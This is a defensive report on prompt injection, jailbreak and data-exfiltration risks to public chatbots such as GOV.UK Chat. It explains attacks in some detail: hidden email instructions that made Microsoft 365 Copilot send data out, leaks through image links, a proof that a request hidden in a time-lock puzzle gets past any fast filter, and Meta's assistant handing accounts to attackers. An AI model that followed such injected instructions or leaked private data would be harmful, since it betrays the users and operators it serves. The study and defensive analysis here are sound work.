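Even counting refusals misses some of the harm. Pfister and colleagues found that a long, protective system prompt made the chatbot's answers to harmless questions shorter and changed their content, even when it refused none of them. Length is a crude measure of quality, since a shorter answer is sometimes better, but an operator who counts only refusals could make the service worse for everyone without noticing.

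Combining defences helped. The researchers tested players' final prompts against three defences: a search for certain words, a check by a language model, and a strong system prompt. Only 14.5% of the attacks were blocked by all three, so each defence caught some that another missed. A level that combined them was the hardest in the game. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who tried it won, depending on the chatbot's task, and those players had already beaten each defence separately.

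Ending a session after three blocked prompts would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past all three defences, because most of those attackers had failed several times first. The rule would rarely affect ordinary users if false alarms were rare and independent. With a false positive rate of 1%, about one user in 9,000 would have three of ten questions blocked, but with a rate of 10%, one in 14 would. False alarms are not independent in practice, because someone with an innocent question about poison will probably rephrase it after a refusal, and the filter may block it again for the same reason.

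Narrower chatbots were generally harder to beat. With GPT-4o mini, players solved an average of 1.50 levels against a general assistant and 1.12 against one limited to certain topics. This is encouraging for a government service that answers questions only about taxes or permits. However, the models are now old, and guarding one password is much simpler than deciding which answers about benefits or medicines are harmful.

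### An adaptive test is only as strong as its attacker

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested the same defences against a static and an adaptive attack, and found that the adaptive attack often did worse. The tests used AI agents that carry out tasks such as booking travel, with malicious instructions hidden in the text the agents read. The static attack used one standard wording. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote the instructions six times and was told after each attempt whether it had worked against the defended agent.

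The table shows how often the attacker achieved its goal on AgentDojo, a public benchmark, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. CAD is the researchers' own detector.

| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| Segment | 53.8% | 22.9% |
| PromptLocate | 43.8% | 21.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.8% | 33.8% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| CAD | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The first row explains the odd results. Even with no defence to get around, the rewritten attacks worked less often than the originals, so the rewriting must have made them less persuasive. A real attacker would keep using a wording that already worked, so the higher figure in each row is the better estimate of the risk, and even that is a minimum. Segment still let through 53.8% of the standard attacks, so it did not become safer when the attacker adapted.

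The results for PIGuard show why adaptive tests are still necessary. PIGuard seemed perfect on the static test, but a mediocre attacker using six rewrites beat it in more than a quarter of cases.

The choice of attacker also made a large difference in Jain and colleagues' battles. Against the same three defenders, Opus won 16.8% of its battles as the attacker, Gemini 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 would have found less than a third of the risk found by one who used Opus. Using all three attackers uncovered about twice as many different successful messages as using the best one alone, but took three times as many battles.

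A weak attacker can also make long conversations seem safer than they are. In *ADVERSA* (2026), three of the four successful jailbreaks happened in the first round. But the attacking model's training limited how well it could plan over several turns, so the paper does not conclude that later rounds are harmless. The three models used as judges also sometimes disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

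In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most of the twelve had found almost no successful attacks.

A low attack success rate in an adaptive test is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports who or what the attacker was, how many attempts it had and how much it could learn from each one.

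### Defenders who adapt

Defenders can learn from failed and successful attacks as well. The most direct method is to retrain a detector on new versions of the attacks. Liu and colleagues' detector, CAD, examines a document one sentence at a time and removes the sentences it considers malicious. As in a document search, lists of numbers represent meaning, and for each sentence CAD calculates

effect in context = meaning(request + document) − meaning(request + document without the sentence)

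The detector uses both the meaning of a sentence alone and how much the sentence changes the meaning of the page. An instruction to transfer money changes the meaning of a page of hotel reviews more than that of a guide to making payments, so the detector can treat the instruction differently on each page.

The researchers then had a language model paraphrase the malicious sentences in seven styles and trained CAD further, using

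loss = α × (error on paraphrased attacks) + (1 − α) × (error on original examples)

A larger α gives the paraphrases more weight. On AgentDojo, the results were as follows.

| α | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% |
| 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 24.6% | 0% |

A very small α reduced successful attacks with almost no loss of usefulness. Raising it to 0.05 stopped every attack in the test, but the agent also failed at more than a quarter of the tasks it had previously completed, because the detector was removing sentences the agent needed. Raising it further made the agent less useful without any measurable benefit in the test. The loss was much greater on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more complicated tasks, where an α of 0.05 cut the share of tasks completed from 36.7% to 3.3%.

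It is encouraging that the paraphrases helped at all, since the model wrote them in advance without trying to beat the detector. The 0% is less impressive than it looks because the same attacker had made attacks worse by rewriting them.

Retraining a whole detector can also be slow, and the new version may do worse on prompts that the old one classified correctly. BAGEL avoids this because its operator can add a classifier without changing the existing ones. Hassan and colleagues tested this by adding a classifier for WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that BAGEL had not been trained on. The best setup used a router, a small model that sends each prompt to the classifier most likely to suit it, and raised BAGEL's F1 score on those prompts from 0.70 to 0.92. When more classifiers voted on each prompt, the gain was smaller because the old classifiers outvoted the new one.

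The score of 0.92 probably overstates how well BAGEL would handle a new attack. The added classifier was trained on one part of WildJailbreak and the test used another, an arrangement that Fomin found to inflate scores. Still, the result shows that an operator can respond to a known group of attacks by training one small model and retraining the router, if there is one.

A filter update that catches new attacks may let old ones back in or block more innocent questions. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, SecWest's description of a conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, proposes that automated agents keep attacking the live filter while developers retrain it on the attacks it missed and the legitimate prompts it blocked. The developers would release the new version only if it still catches enough attacks and its false alarms stay within a set limit.

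Suppose the current filter catches 900 of 1,000 known attacks and wrongly flags 80 of 10,000 harmless questions, and the operator allows at most 100 false alarms. An update would fail if it caught 940 attacks but raised 150 false alarms, or if it stopped a new kind of attack but caught only 870 of the old ones. A fixed test set is useful for this comparison because the operator can test both versions on the same requests. The operator still has to add new attacks to the set, or each update will be a little better suited to old attacks.

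Other defences change their behaviour during an attack. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that follow a series of attacks, update their policy and give attackers misleading replies to waste their time and resources. Such replies would be risky on a public service, because a user mistaken for an attacker might act on false information about medicines or benefits. A refusal would at least prompt that user to look elsewhere.

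### A theoretical limit on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that some language models cannot be protected by any filter that runs much faster than the model, as most filters do, however well the filter is trained.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computing. The standard version depends on the calculation

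r^(2^t) mod n

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The person who made the puzzle knows the two primes and can use them to take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, anyone else has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row, and using more computers at once doesn't help. If *t* is large enough, the model has time to finish and the filter doesn't.

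A message that looked like a puzzle would be easy to block, so Ball and colleagues hide it in an ordinary-looking prompt. A program that writes such prompts normally chooses many times at random between plausible words. They use the locked message, which also looks random, to determine those choices instead. The filter can't distinguish the resulting prompt from an innocent one, but the model works out which choices were made, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request.

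The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe and that harmless prompts vary enough to hide a message. The second assumption would fail for a service that replaced its text box with a menu of 20 questions. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the model was built to look for hidden puzzles and obey them.

An honestly trained model has no such habit. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Gluch, points out that the theorem does not prove that any existing chatbot is open to attack. Quanta Magazine overstates the result by applying it to every current and future filter-based system. The theorem does show that an operator can't put a fast filter in front of an arbitrary untrusted model and be certain that the combination is safe.

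Ball and colleagues admit that their model's behavior is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. Quanta Magazine reports some support for this from researchers inspired by the theory, who devised a much simpler disguise that several commercial chatbots could undo but their filters could not. The difference in computing power between a chatbot and its filter is therefore a practical weakness, even though the theorem doesn't prove that every chatbot has it.

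The theorem does not cover some defences. In October 2025, GOV.UK Chat used the same model to check questions and to answer them, so its check was not obviously weaker than the model it protected. Marinov and Fitzgerald warn that prompts designed for an equally powerful filter might still fool it. Probes are also an exception, because a model that had decoded a hidden message might leave some trace of the message in its activations, though nobody has proved that a probe would find that trace.

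Ball and colleagues prove a similar limit for filters that check the model's replies, but only where the filter can't easily tell whether a reply is harmful, as with a long business plan whose effects nobody can foresee. A reply that contains a customer's card number or an exact copy of the system prompt is much easier to recognise, although a paraphrase of the system prompt would get past a check for exact copies.

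## How data can leak from a chatbot, and what prevents it

An attacker who gets past every filter can obtain only what the chatbot or the software around it can reach. An operator can check replies for sensitive text, restrict who may open each data store, or keep the data out of the system. The most important safeguard depends on where the data is.

| Data | Who could reach it | What usually decides the outcome |
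|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Any user who gets the model to repeat it | Leaving secrets out of it, with a filter on replies as a backup |
| Retrieved documents | Any user whose question makes the software fetch them | Permissions applied during the search |
| Other users' conversations | Staff, and anyone who breaks into the logs | Permissions on the logs, and keeping less in them |
| Linked accounts and tools | Anyone whose text the model reads | The permissions the operator gives the model |
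| Training data | Anyone who can question the model | Leaving the data out of training |

The system prompt goes to the model with every question, so the operator has to rely on the model not to repeat it or on a filter to block it, which is weak protection for a password. If the chatbot needs to look something up in a database, ordinary software can hold the password and log in without showing it to the model.

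Permissions protect documents much more strongly. Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot what her colleagues earn. If the search runs with her own permissions, it won't open the salary file, however she words the question. If it runs with an administrator's permissions and the system prompt only tells the model to keep salaries confidential, a jailbreak may expose them.

The model usually has no access to other people's conversations, because the software gives it only the current user's. Those conversations leak mainly from the databases where operators store them. A model can also memorise passages from its training data and repeat them to strangers, and such passages are hard to remove from a trained model. GDS does not train GOV.UK Chat's model, so one user's question can't appear in another's answer that way.

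### A chatbot with little to give up

GOV.UK publishes some personal data for legal reasons. Its employment tribunal decisions, for example, name the people involved. Anyone can read those pages, but a chatbot could gather scattered mentions of one person into a single answer. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes removing pages with personal data from the first version of the chatbot, so that the software could not send them to the model.

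The filter uses metadata, the labels attached to each page, such as its document type. Before building the index that GOV.UK Chat searches, the software removes whole documents of types likely to contain personal data. GDS also removes content it considers unsuitable for a chatbot. Together, these removals reduce more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000, according to GDS's October 2025 record.

Filtering by document type can miss personal data, such as an official's name on a page of ordinary guidance, and it can remove useful pages that the chatbot then can't answer from. GDS refers to a separate analysis of how well the filter works but gives no error rate in the record, and in its privacy notice it claims only to have reduced the likelihood of personal data reaching the model. Still, removing a page is far more dependable than instructing the model not to reveal it, because an attacker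 can't persuade the model to repeat a page it isn't given.

GDS also runs a private instance of Anthropic's model inside an Amazon Web Services account that GDS controls, so Anthropic receives neither the questions nor the answers and cannot leak them. This does not stop a user from manipulating the model, which behaves the same way wherever it runs, so the check on finished answers is still the last safeguard.

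An attacker who got past all of this could obtain the system prompt, some passages from public web pages and their own earlier questions. GDS would be embarrassed and would have to rewrite its prompts. No member of the public would lose private information, because the model has no access to other departments' services, such as Universal Credit, or to the details people provide when they apply for a passport.

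GOV.UK Chat's most sensitive data is its record of what people have asked. GDS encrypts this record, but clearing the history on a phone does not immediately delete the copy on the server. Members of the GOV.UK AI team need permission to read these records, and the administration system logs who has used it. An attacker would be more likely to get the records by stealing a staff member's login than by prompting the chatbot.

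### An assistant that reads private mail

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a workplace assistant that can read a user's emails, chats and files. In January 2025 the security company Aim reported a flaw in it called EchoLeak. An attacker only had to send the victim an email containing hidden instructions. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the assistant could fetch that email, follow the instructions and send private data to the attacker's server. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything.

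Aim Security demonstrated that Microsoft 365 Copilot could leak internal memos, strategic documents and personal identifiers with no visible sign to the user or to administrators, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-32711. The company said attackers had not obtained any user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

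In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison attributes the flaw to what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. Removing any one stops the theft. GOV.UK Chat largely lacks all three, while an email assistant has the first two by its nature.

| | GOV.UK Chat | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
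|---|---|---|
| Private data within the model's reach | The user's own conversation | Work emails, chats and files |
| Who can write text that the model reads | The user and government publishers | Anyone who can send the user an email |
| Where the output can go | To the person who asked | To that person and, through the flaws, to an outside server |
| Likely result of a successful attack | An unsuitable answer or a leaked prompt | Theft of confidential documents |

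The comparison also applies to public chatbots, although Copilot is not one. If a bank lets its customer chatbot read account records and incoming messages, the chatbot fits the right-hand column more closely than the middle one.

Copilot remained vulnerable after EchoLeak was fixed, because it still had to read both private data and strangers' emails. In June 2026, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* described SearchLeak, which put emails, stored files and one-time login codes at risk. The victim had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, so filters for suspicious websites might have missed it. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* covered CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that Microsoft also patched. The attack included planting false entries in the assistant's long-term memory.

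Then in December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, found by Cato AI Labs. Like EchoLeak, they began with an email, but the data got out by different routes. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), Microsoft closed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real attacks. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reported that Atlassian, which makes workplace software, had also fixed a flaw that let a single crafted link turn its assistant against the company using it.

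A filter on users' questions would have done little to stop EchoLeak or ReLeak, because the victim's question was harmless. A filter on incoming emails might have caught some of the hidden instructions, but an attacker can reword an email as easily as a question.

### Thefts that involved no trick question

The largest known losses of chatbot data had simpler causes. In August 2025, thieves stole access tokens belonging to Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft. An access token is a code that lets one program log in to another without a password, and Drift's customers had given it tokens for their Salesforce databases so that it could record sales enquiries. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of customer data, then searched it for passwords and other credentials. The theft may have affected hundreds of companies. Salesloft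 and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. The thieves didn't need to send Drift a message, so no check on messages could have stopped them. The stolen tokens would have been far less useful if they had allowed Drift to add enquiries without reading the rest of the database.

McDonald's used a chatbot called Olivia, made by Paradox.ai, to screen job applicants. In the summer of 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry guessed the password to an old test account and found they could open other applicants' records by changing a number in a request. *Wired* reported that the system held up to 64 million records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and conversations with the chatbot. The researchers looked at only a handful, and Paradox.ai quickly fixed the faults. This was also a failure of permissions, because the software never checked whether the person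 requesting a record was entitled to it.

Several operators have left conversations where outsiders could read them. One was Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes people's questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reported that the exposed messages included questions about suicide and making drugs. The researcher who found them put the total at 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). Malwarebytes traced the leak to a well-known mistake in setting up the database, so the messages would have been exposed even if the models had been perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

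Two similar cases followed in 2026. LLMBase's *Sears AI Chatbot Data Exposed Customer Personal Details and Phone Call Recordings* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *Wired*, reported that 3.7 million chat logs and 1.4 million audio recordings were exposed. An open storage area at 302.ai contained 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, but Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reported that nobody had confirmed any malicious access. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* describes a retailer's exposed chats and a break-in at a consulting firm, where an AI agent compromised an internal knowledge system.

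Faults in a chatbot's website can also expose conversations. In October 2026, researchers found that opening a specially made public ChatGPT conversation could leak all of a user's private ones, because the page ran the attacker's code. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) reported that OpenAI fixed the flaw eight days after learning of it, and that the researchers had tested it only on their own accounts.

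These cases suggest that an operator worried about exfiltration should check its database settings, staff passwords and access tokens before buying another classifier. They do not prove that prompt injection is a minor threat. Researchers can find an open database by scanning the internet, whereas a successful injection may leave nothing for the victim to notice, as Aim's demonstration showed.

### Meta's account recovery assistant

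One large case in 2026 did depend on what people typed. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta introduced an AI support assistant in March and let it reset passwords so that it could "resolve account issues from start to finish". Attackers got it to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June that the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force had briefly displayed pro-Iranian images.

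Meta later disclosed that attackers had taken more than 20,000 Instagram accounts (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*). Meta had announced a fix early on, but The Next Web noted that more users reported losing their accounts the following day.

Screening might have caught people who pasted in instructions found online, or one person asking about many accounts. It would have struggled with a single polite request. Someone locked out of her own account and a thief trying to take it can type the same sentence, and a classifier that reads only that sentence cannot tell them apart. The software needed to verify who was asking before it changed anything, regardless of what the model had concluded from the conversation. It could have done this by sending a code to the address already on file.

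Meta's own description of the breach offers some evidence for this. Whittaker (2026) explains in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that the attack worked only on accounts without two-factor authentication. Equally persuasive thieves could apparently still fail on accounts that required a second proof of identity.

### Can filtering be enough?

David C of the NCSC doubts that anyone can fully prevent prompt injection. He compares an LLM to a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy by making it check whose request it is carrying out, but he argues that no such repair is available for an LLM, which he calls "inherently confusable".

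He therefore wants designers to rely mainly on ordinary software that limits what the system can do, whatever the model writes. They should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can, and ask what the worst result would be. If an organisation could not tolerate that result, an LLM may be the wrong technology. He is also wary of blocklists and of any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection.

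Model developers accept that attacks will sometimes succeed, but argue that training and detection make them much rarer. David C agrees that such measures help. He cites a 2024 Microsoft study in which Hines and colleagues marked outside text so that the model could recognise it as data. They reported that marking cut the attack success rate from over 50% to below 2%. However, the study used fixed attacks, and Nasr and colleagues later attacked the same method as one of twelve defences.

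The adaptive tests described earlier give both sides some support. Liu and colleagues' detector stopped most of the rewritten attacks, although the attacker was weak, and the models in Jain and colleagues' battles almost never lost in the first round. A developer can fairly call that good protection against a casual attempt. But one of those models lost about one battle in six within 15 rounds, which is much too often for an assistant with access to medical records.

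A simple formula helps to show how the two approaches fit together:

expected loss = number of attempts × success rate × loss per success

Suppose an attacker sends a malicious email to 1,000 employees, each attempt has a 1% chance of working, and every success exposes 2,000 messages. The expected loss is 20,000 messages. A detector that cuts the success rate to 0.1% reduces the expected loss to 2,000. Limiting the assistant to the 20 most relevant messages instead reduces it to 200. Doing both reduces it to 20.

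The detector is worth having, but its benefit is less certain than the arithmetic implies. Even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding against at least one employee. An attacker who can keep revising the email will do better still. Practice does not help the attacker get past the 20-message limit, because ordinary software enforces it whatever the attacker writes.

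That software can have faults too. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) describes a flaw, since patched, that defeated a ChatGPT setting meant to prevent this kind of theft. One of the ReLeak attacks got data out through an area for running code that was supposed to block outgoing traffic. But engineers can find and fix the fault in a block like that, which they can't yet do for a model's tendency to follow the wrong instructions. David C's order of priorities seems right for any chatbot that holds private data. For one like GOV.UK Chat, where the main danger is a bad answer, filters matter more because permissions have little to protect.

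### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs for its task. A chatbot that tells customers when their parcels will arrive needs to read one customer's delivery dates. It doesn't need to read the whole customer table or change any data. The operator should enforce these limits in the database, using the identity of the signed-in customer rather than a name or number that the model supplies.

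A model's privileges can also change during a conversation. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's text should drop to that party's level of privilege. After reading a stranger's email, an assistant should be able to do only what the operator would let that stranger do. It could summarise the email, but it could not search the company's files or send a message until the software had removed the stranger's text from its context.

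This would have blocked EchoLeak, but it also rules out some of the most useful things an assistant can do. For example, a manager may want to know whether a supplier's new quote, which arrived by email, is higher than the price in last year's contract. To answer, the assistant has to read both the supplier's email and the private contract.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes a way around this with a system called CaMeL, which uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted documents and extracts facts such as a price or a date, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from, so it can block a contract from being sent to an address that appeared only in a stranger's email. Hidden text in the quote might still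 make the assistant report the wrong price, but it could not add a step that sends the contract away.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for a system with no defence. That is a small loss for a company handling confidential contracts. Someone also has to write the rules for which information may go where, and a rule that is too loose will let data out even if the software works correctly.

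### Links that carry data out

A web address can contain any text, and the server it points to receives that text when a browser opens it. If an attacker gets a model to write a link to the attacker's server with a customer's details in the address, anyone who follows the link sends the details to the attacker. Images are riskier because many programs load them as soon as the reply appears, without waiting for a click.

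Operators can have their software remove every link and picture whose address is not on an approved list. A stricter rule allows only complete addresses that the software supplied, so the model cannot add anything to them. This rule would suit GOV.UK Chat because its answers cite the GOV.UK pages that its search finds. GDS introduced these citations so that users could check the answers, and because models sometimes invent links, but the citations also make an unexpected outside address easy to recognise.

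An approved list is weaker when it covers whole websites, since many large sites host files for anyone or redirect visitors elsewhere. It also covers only one route by which data can leave. One ReLeak attack used the address of a picture, another used a link to a saved file, and the third used a piece of code, so a rule about pictures alone would have stopped only the first. Each new feature that can contact the outside world, such as web search or sending email, needs its own limit.

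### Detecting a leaked system prompt

Because the model always has the system prompt, operators who want to keep it private need some check on replies. GovTech has put a demonstration of a leak detector online, separate from the one it planned to add to Sentinel. The easiest method is to look for runs of words that the reply shares with the prompt:

overlap = (five-word runs in the reply that also occur in the prompt) / (all five-word runs in the reply)

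A filter can detect a leak of the chatbot's prompt by counting how many runs of five consecutive words in a reply also occur in the prompt. A reply of 104 words contains 100 such runs. If 60 of them also occur in the prompt, the model has almost certainly copied from it. An ordinary reply might share two or three, since the prompt may contain stock phrases that the chatbot is supposed to use. Another method is to put a random string of characters in the prompt and block any reply that contains it. This causes practically no false alarms, but it misses a leak that leaves the string out.

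Neither method catches a translation or a summary, and an attacker could ask about the prompt one rule at a time. Comparing the meanings of the reply and the prompt would catch more of these leaks, but it would also flag honest answers, because a chatbot instructed to discuss only government guidance should be able to tell users so. To set the threshold, an operator would need to test the detector on replies that leak the prompt and on ordinary replies, including those to users who ask why the chatbot has refused to help.

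## What red-teaming can and cannot establish

If a red team gets a chatbot to reveal its system prompt, it has proved that the prompt can leak, and the operator can start fixing the fault immediately. A failed attempt proves much less, because the prompt may be well protected or the testers may have been a few colleagues who spent only an afternoon trying. Failure is evidence only about the risk from similar attackers, so readers need to know who the testers were and what the operator allowed them to do.

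### The choices behind a result

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could run such a test. Its hypothetical developer worries about a novice using an AI assistant to cause large-scale harm, but most of the advice also applies to a public chatbot.

Testers should have at least the access and information that real attackers will have. If the developer plans to publish a description of its safeguards, the testers should get it first. GDS keeps GOV.UK Chat's prompts private, so a test without them would show how well the service resists attacks today. Giving testers the prompts would show what could happen if they leaked.

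The findings also depend on whether testers attack the bare model, the model with its guardrails, or the whole service with its accounts, limits and databases. When Anthropic tested its weapons classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software, which a test of the classifiers alone would have missed, could create effective jailbreaks.

Clymer and colleagues propose hiring contractors with a record of evading safeguards and offering a public bounty, because a varied group will try more kinds of attack. Like real attackers, the testers could search for months, copy jailbreaks from social media and buy them on black markets.

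Red-teamers also need a reason to succeed. An employee who owns shares in the developer may lose money if a finding delays the launch, and any tester can lose interest after a week of refusals. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a bonus for raising the measured risk, dropping the weakest performers and excluding people with a stake in the launch. GOV.UK Chat's early testers seem to have had weaker incentives. GDS's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes them as colleagues from across government who tried their hardest to make the chatbot misbehave, and it doesn't mention a prize.

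A red-teaming exercise also needs a rule for what counts as a success. A tester may extract an answer to a dangerous question without knowing enough chemistry to tell whether it is right. The developer can penalise wrong submissions, which is realistic because an attacker who follows bad instructions loses time. It can instead let testers resubmit without penalty, as Anthropic did in one of its bounty programmes. Or it can show testers the correct answer in advance, which makes their task easiest and gives the most cautious estimate of the risk.

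Testing a chatbot for offensive or dangerous output provides little evidence about data theft, because testers seeking such output have no reason to ask for another customer's address. To test for data theft, an operator can plant an invented record in each store the chatbot can reach and pay testers for any copy they extract. This also makes grading easy, because the operator only has to check whether the testers obtained the record.

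### Four rounds against Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's published accounts of its own tests show how much these details matter. For each of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared, testers received eight questions about weapons and tried to find one strategy that would get all eight answered. The largest reward was $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round.

Language models turned an unprotected model's answer to each question into a list of key points and graded replies against it. A reply passed if it scored at least half as well as the unprotected model. An attack with more than five passes counted as a serious vulnerability.

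| System | Queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier alone | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals are exact Poisson intervals, which treat discoveries as rare events that occur independently at a steady rate. For the final system, the upper end is the rate at which testers would make no more than one discovery only 2.5% of the time. If *m* is the expected number of discoveries, then

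e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 5.57

and 5.57 in 198,000 queries is 28.1 per million. The lower end comes from the same reasoning about a count of one or more.

All four intervals overlap. A rate of 15 per million would be compatible with every count in the table, so the counts alone don't show which system is strongest.

Two systems can still differ when their intervals overlap, so it is worth comparing the oldest and the final system directly. Together they had 14 discoveries, and the final system received 22% of the queries. If both were equally weak, the chance that the final system would have had at most one of the 14 is

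0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 ≈ 0.15

A result that would occur by chance 15% of the time is not a safe basis for a ranking. The evidence is better for the weaker claim that checking the reply together with the question helps. The three newer systems all do this, and together they had eight discoveries in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the oldest system, the oldest would have had 13 or more of the 21 discoveries only about 4.5% of the time. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because it comes from grouping the systems after seeing the results.

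The rounds also differed in ways that no interval can correct for. For the two later systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with marking schemes, and moved reward money from partial successes to complete ones. The samples probably made testers more effective. The smaller rewards for partial success may have discouraged them from submitting an attack that got answers to only six questions, even though it would still have counted as a serious vulnerability.

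Even the number of queries counted depends partly on the system under test. To exclude people using their access for other work, Anthropic counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A stricter classifier puts more users above that threshold, so more queries are counted and the vulnerability rate falls.

Ranking the systems by the time attacks took gives a different order from ranking them by the number of queries. Four attacks on the oldest system got all eight answers at the required level of detail, and the testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. One attack on the exchange classifier achieved the same result, and it took 100 hours. No attack on the two-stage system did, but its serious vulnerabilities took an average of only 33 hours to find.

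Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found its one serious vulnerability after 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues note that the quickest discovery on every other system took less time. This comparison favours the final system, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single one.

The most important result, given in a footnote, is that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. No one in the programme found an attack that got all eight answers in the required detail, so anyone who relied on the bounty alone would have been wrong about what a more skilled attacker could do. Cunningham and colleagues report no such jailbreak for the final system. They thank three outside organisations, including the British government's AISI, for attacking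 "various versions", but don't say whether the final one was among them.

### What 508 failures can show

GDS reported no successes at all against GOV.UK Chat in its two pilots, only 508 jailbreak attempts that the guardrails prevented. A run of failures still puts a limit on the success rate. Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of working, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is reasonably compatible with the result:

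(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. With 508 attempts, the limit is 3/508, or about 0.6%.

Even at a success rate of 0.6%, a person who made 100 independent attempts would have a 45% chance of getting through at least once. The pilots therefore can't rule out success by a persistent attacker, even if every assumption behind the formula holds.

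Several of these assumptions probably don't hold. For example, the attempts were not independent if a few people made most of them. If 40 users made all 508 attempts, each rewording one idea, the evidence would be closer to 40 failed attempts than to 508, and the upper limit on the success rate would be about 7%.

The 508 attempts also cover two versions of the chatbot. GDS made significant changes between the web pilot and the app pilot, but it doesn't report how many attempts were made in each. The app pilot had about a tenth of the questions. If it also had a tenth of the attempts, only about 51 were against the newer version, which gives a limit of roughly 6%.

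Attackers also learn, so their chance of success can rise with each attempt, as it did in the model battles described earlier. A short pilot with curious users may include very few people who try fifteen times.

GDS recruited the pilot participants and offered them no prize. Some evidently enjoyed testing the chatbot's limits, but volunteers interested in government services are unlikely to include many skilled attackers. The public launch opened the chatbot to anyone with the app.

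The most serious problem is that GDS doesn't explain how it identified the 508 attempts. If it counted only the questions that the jailbreak check blocked, every counted attempt failed by definition, and the figure excludes any that got past the check.

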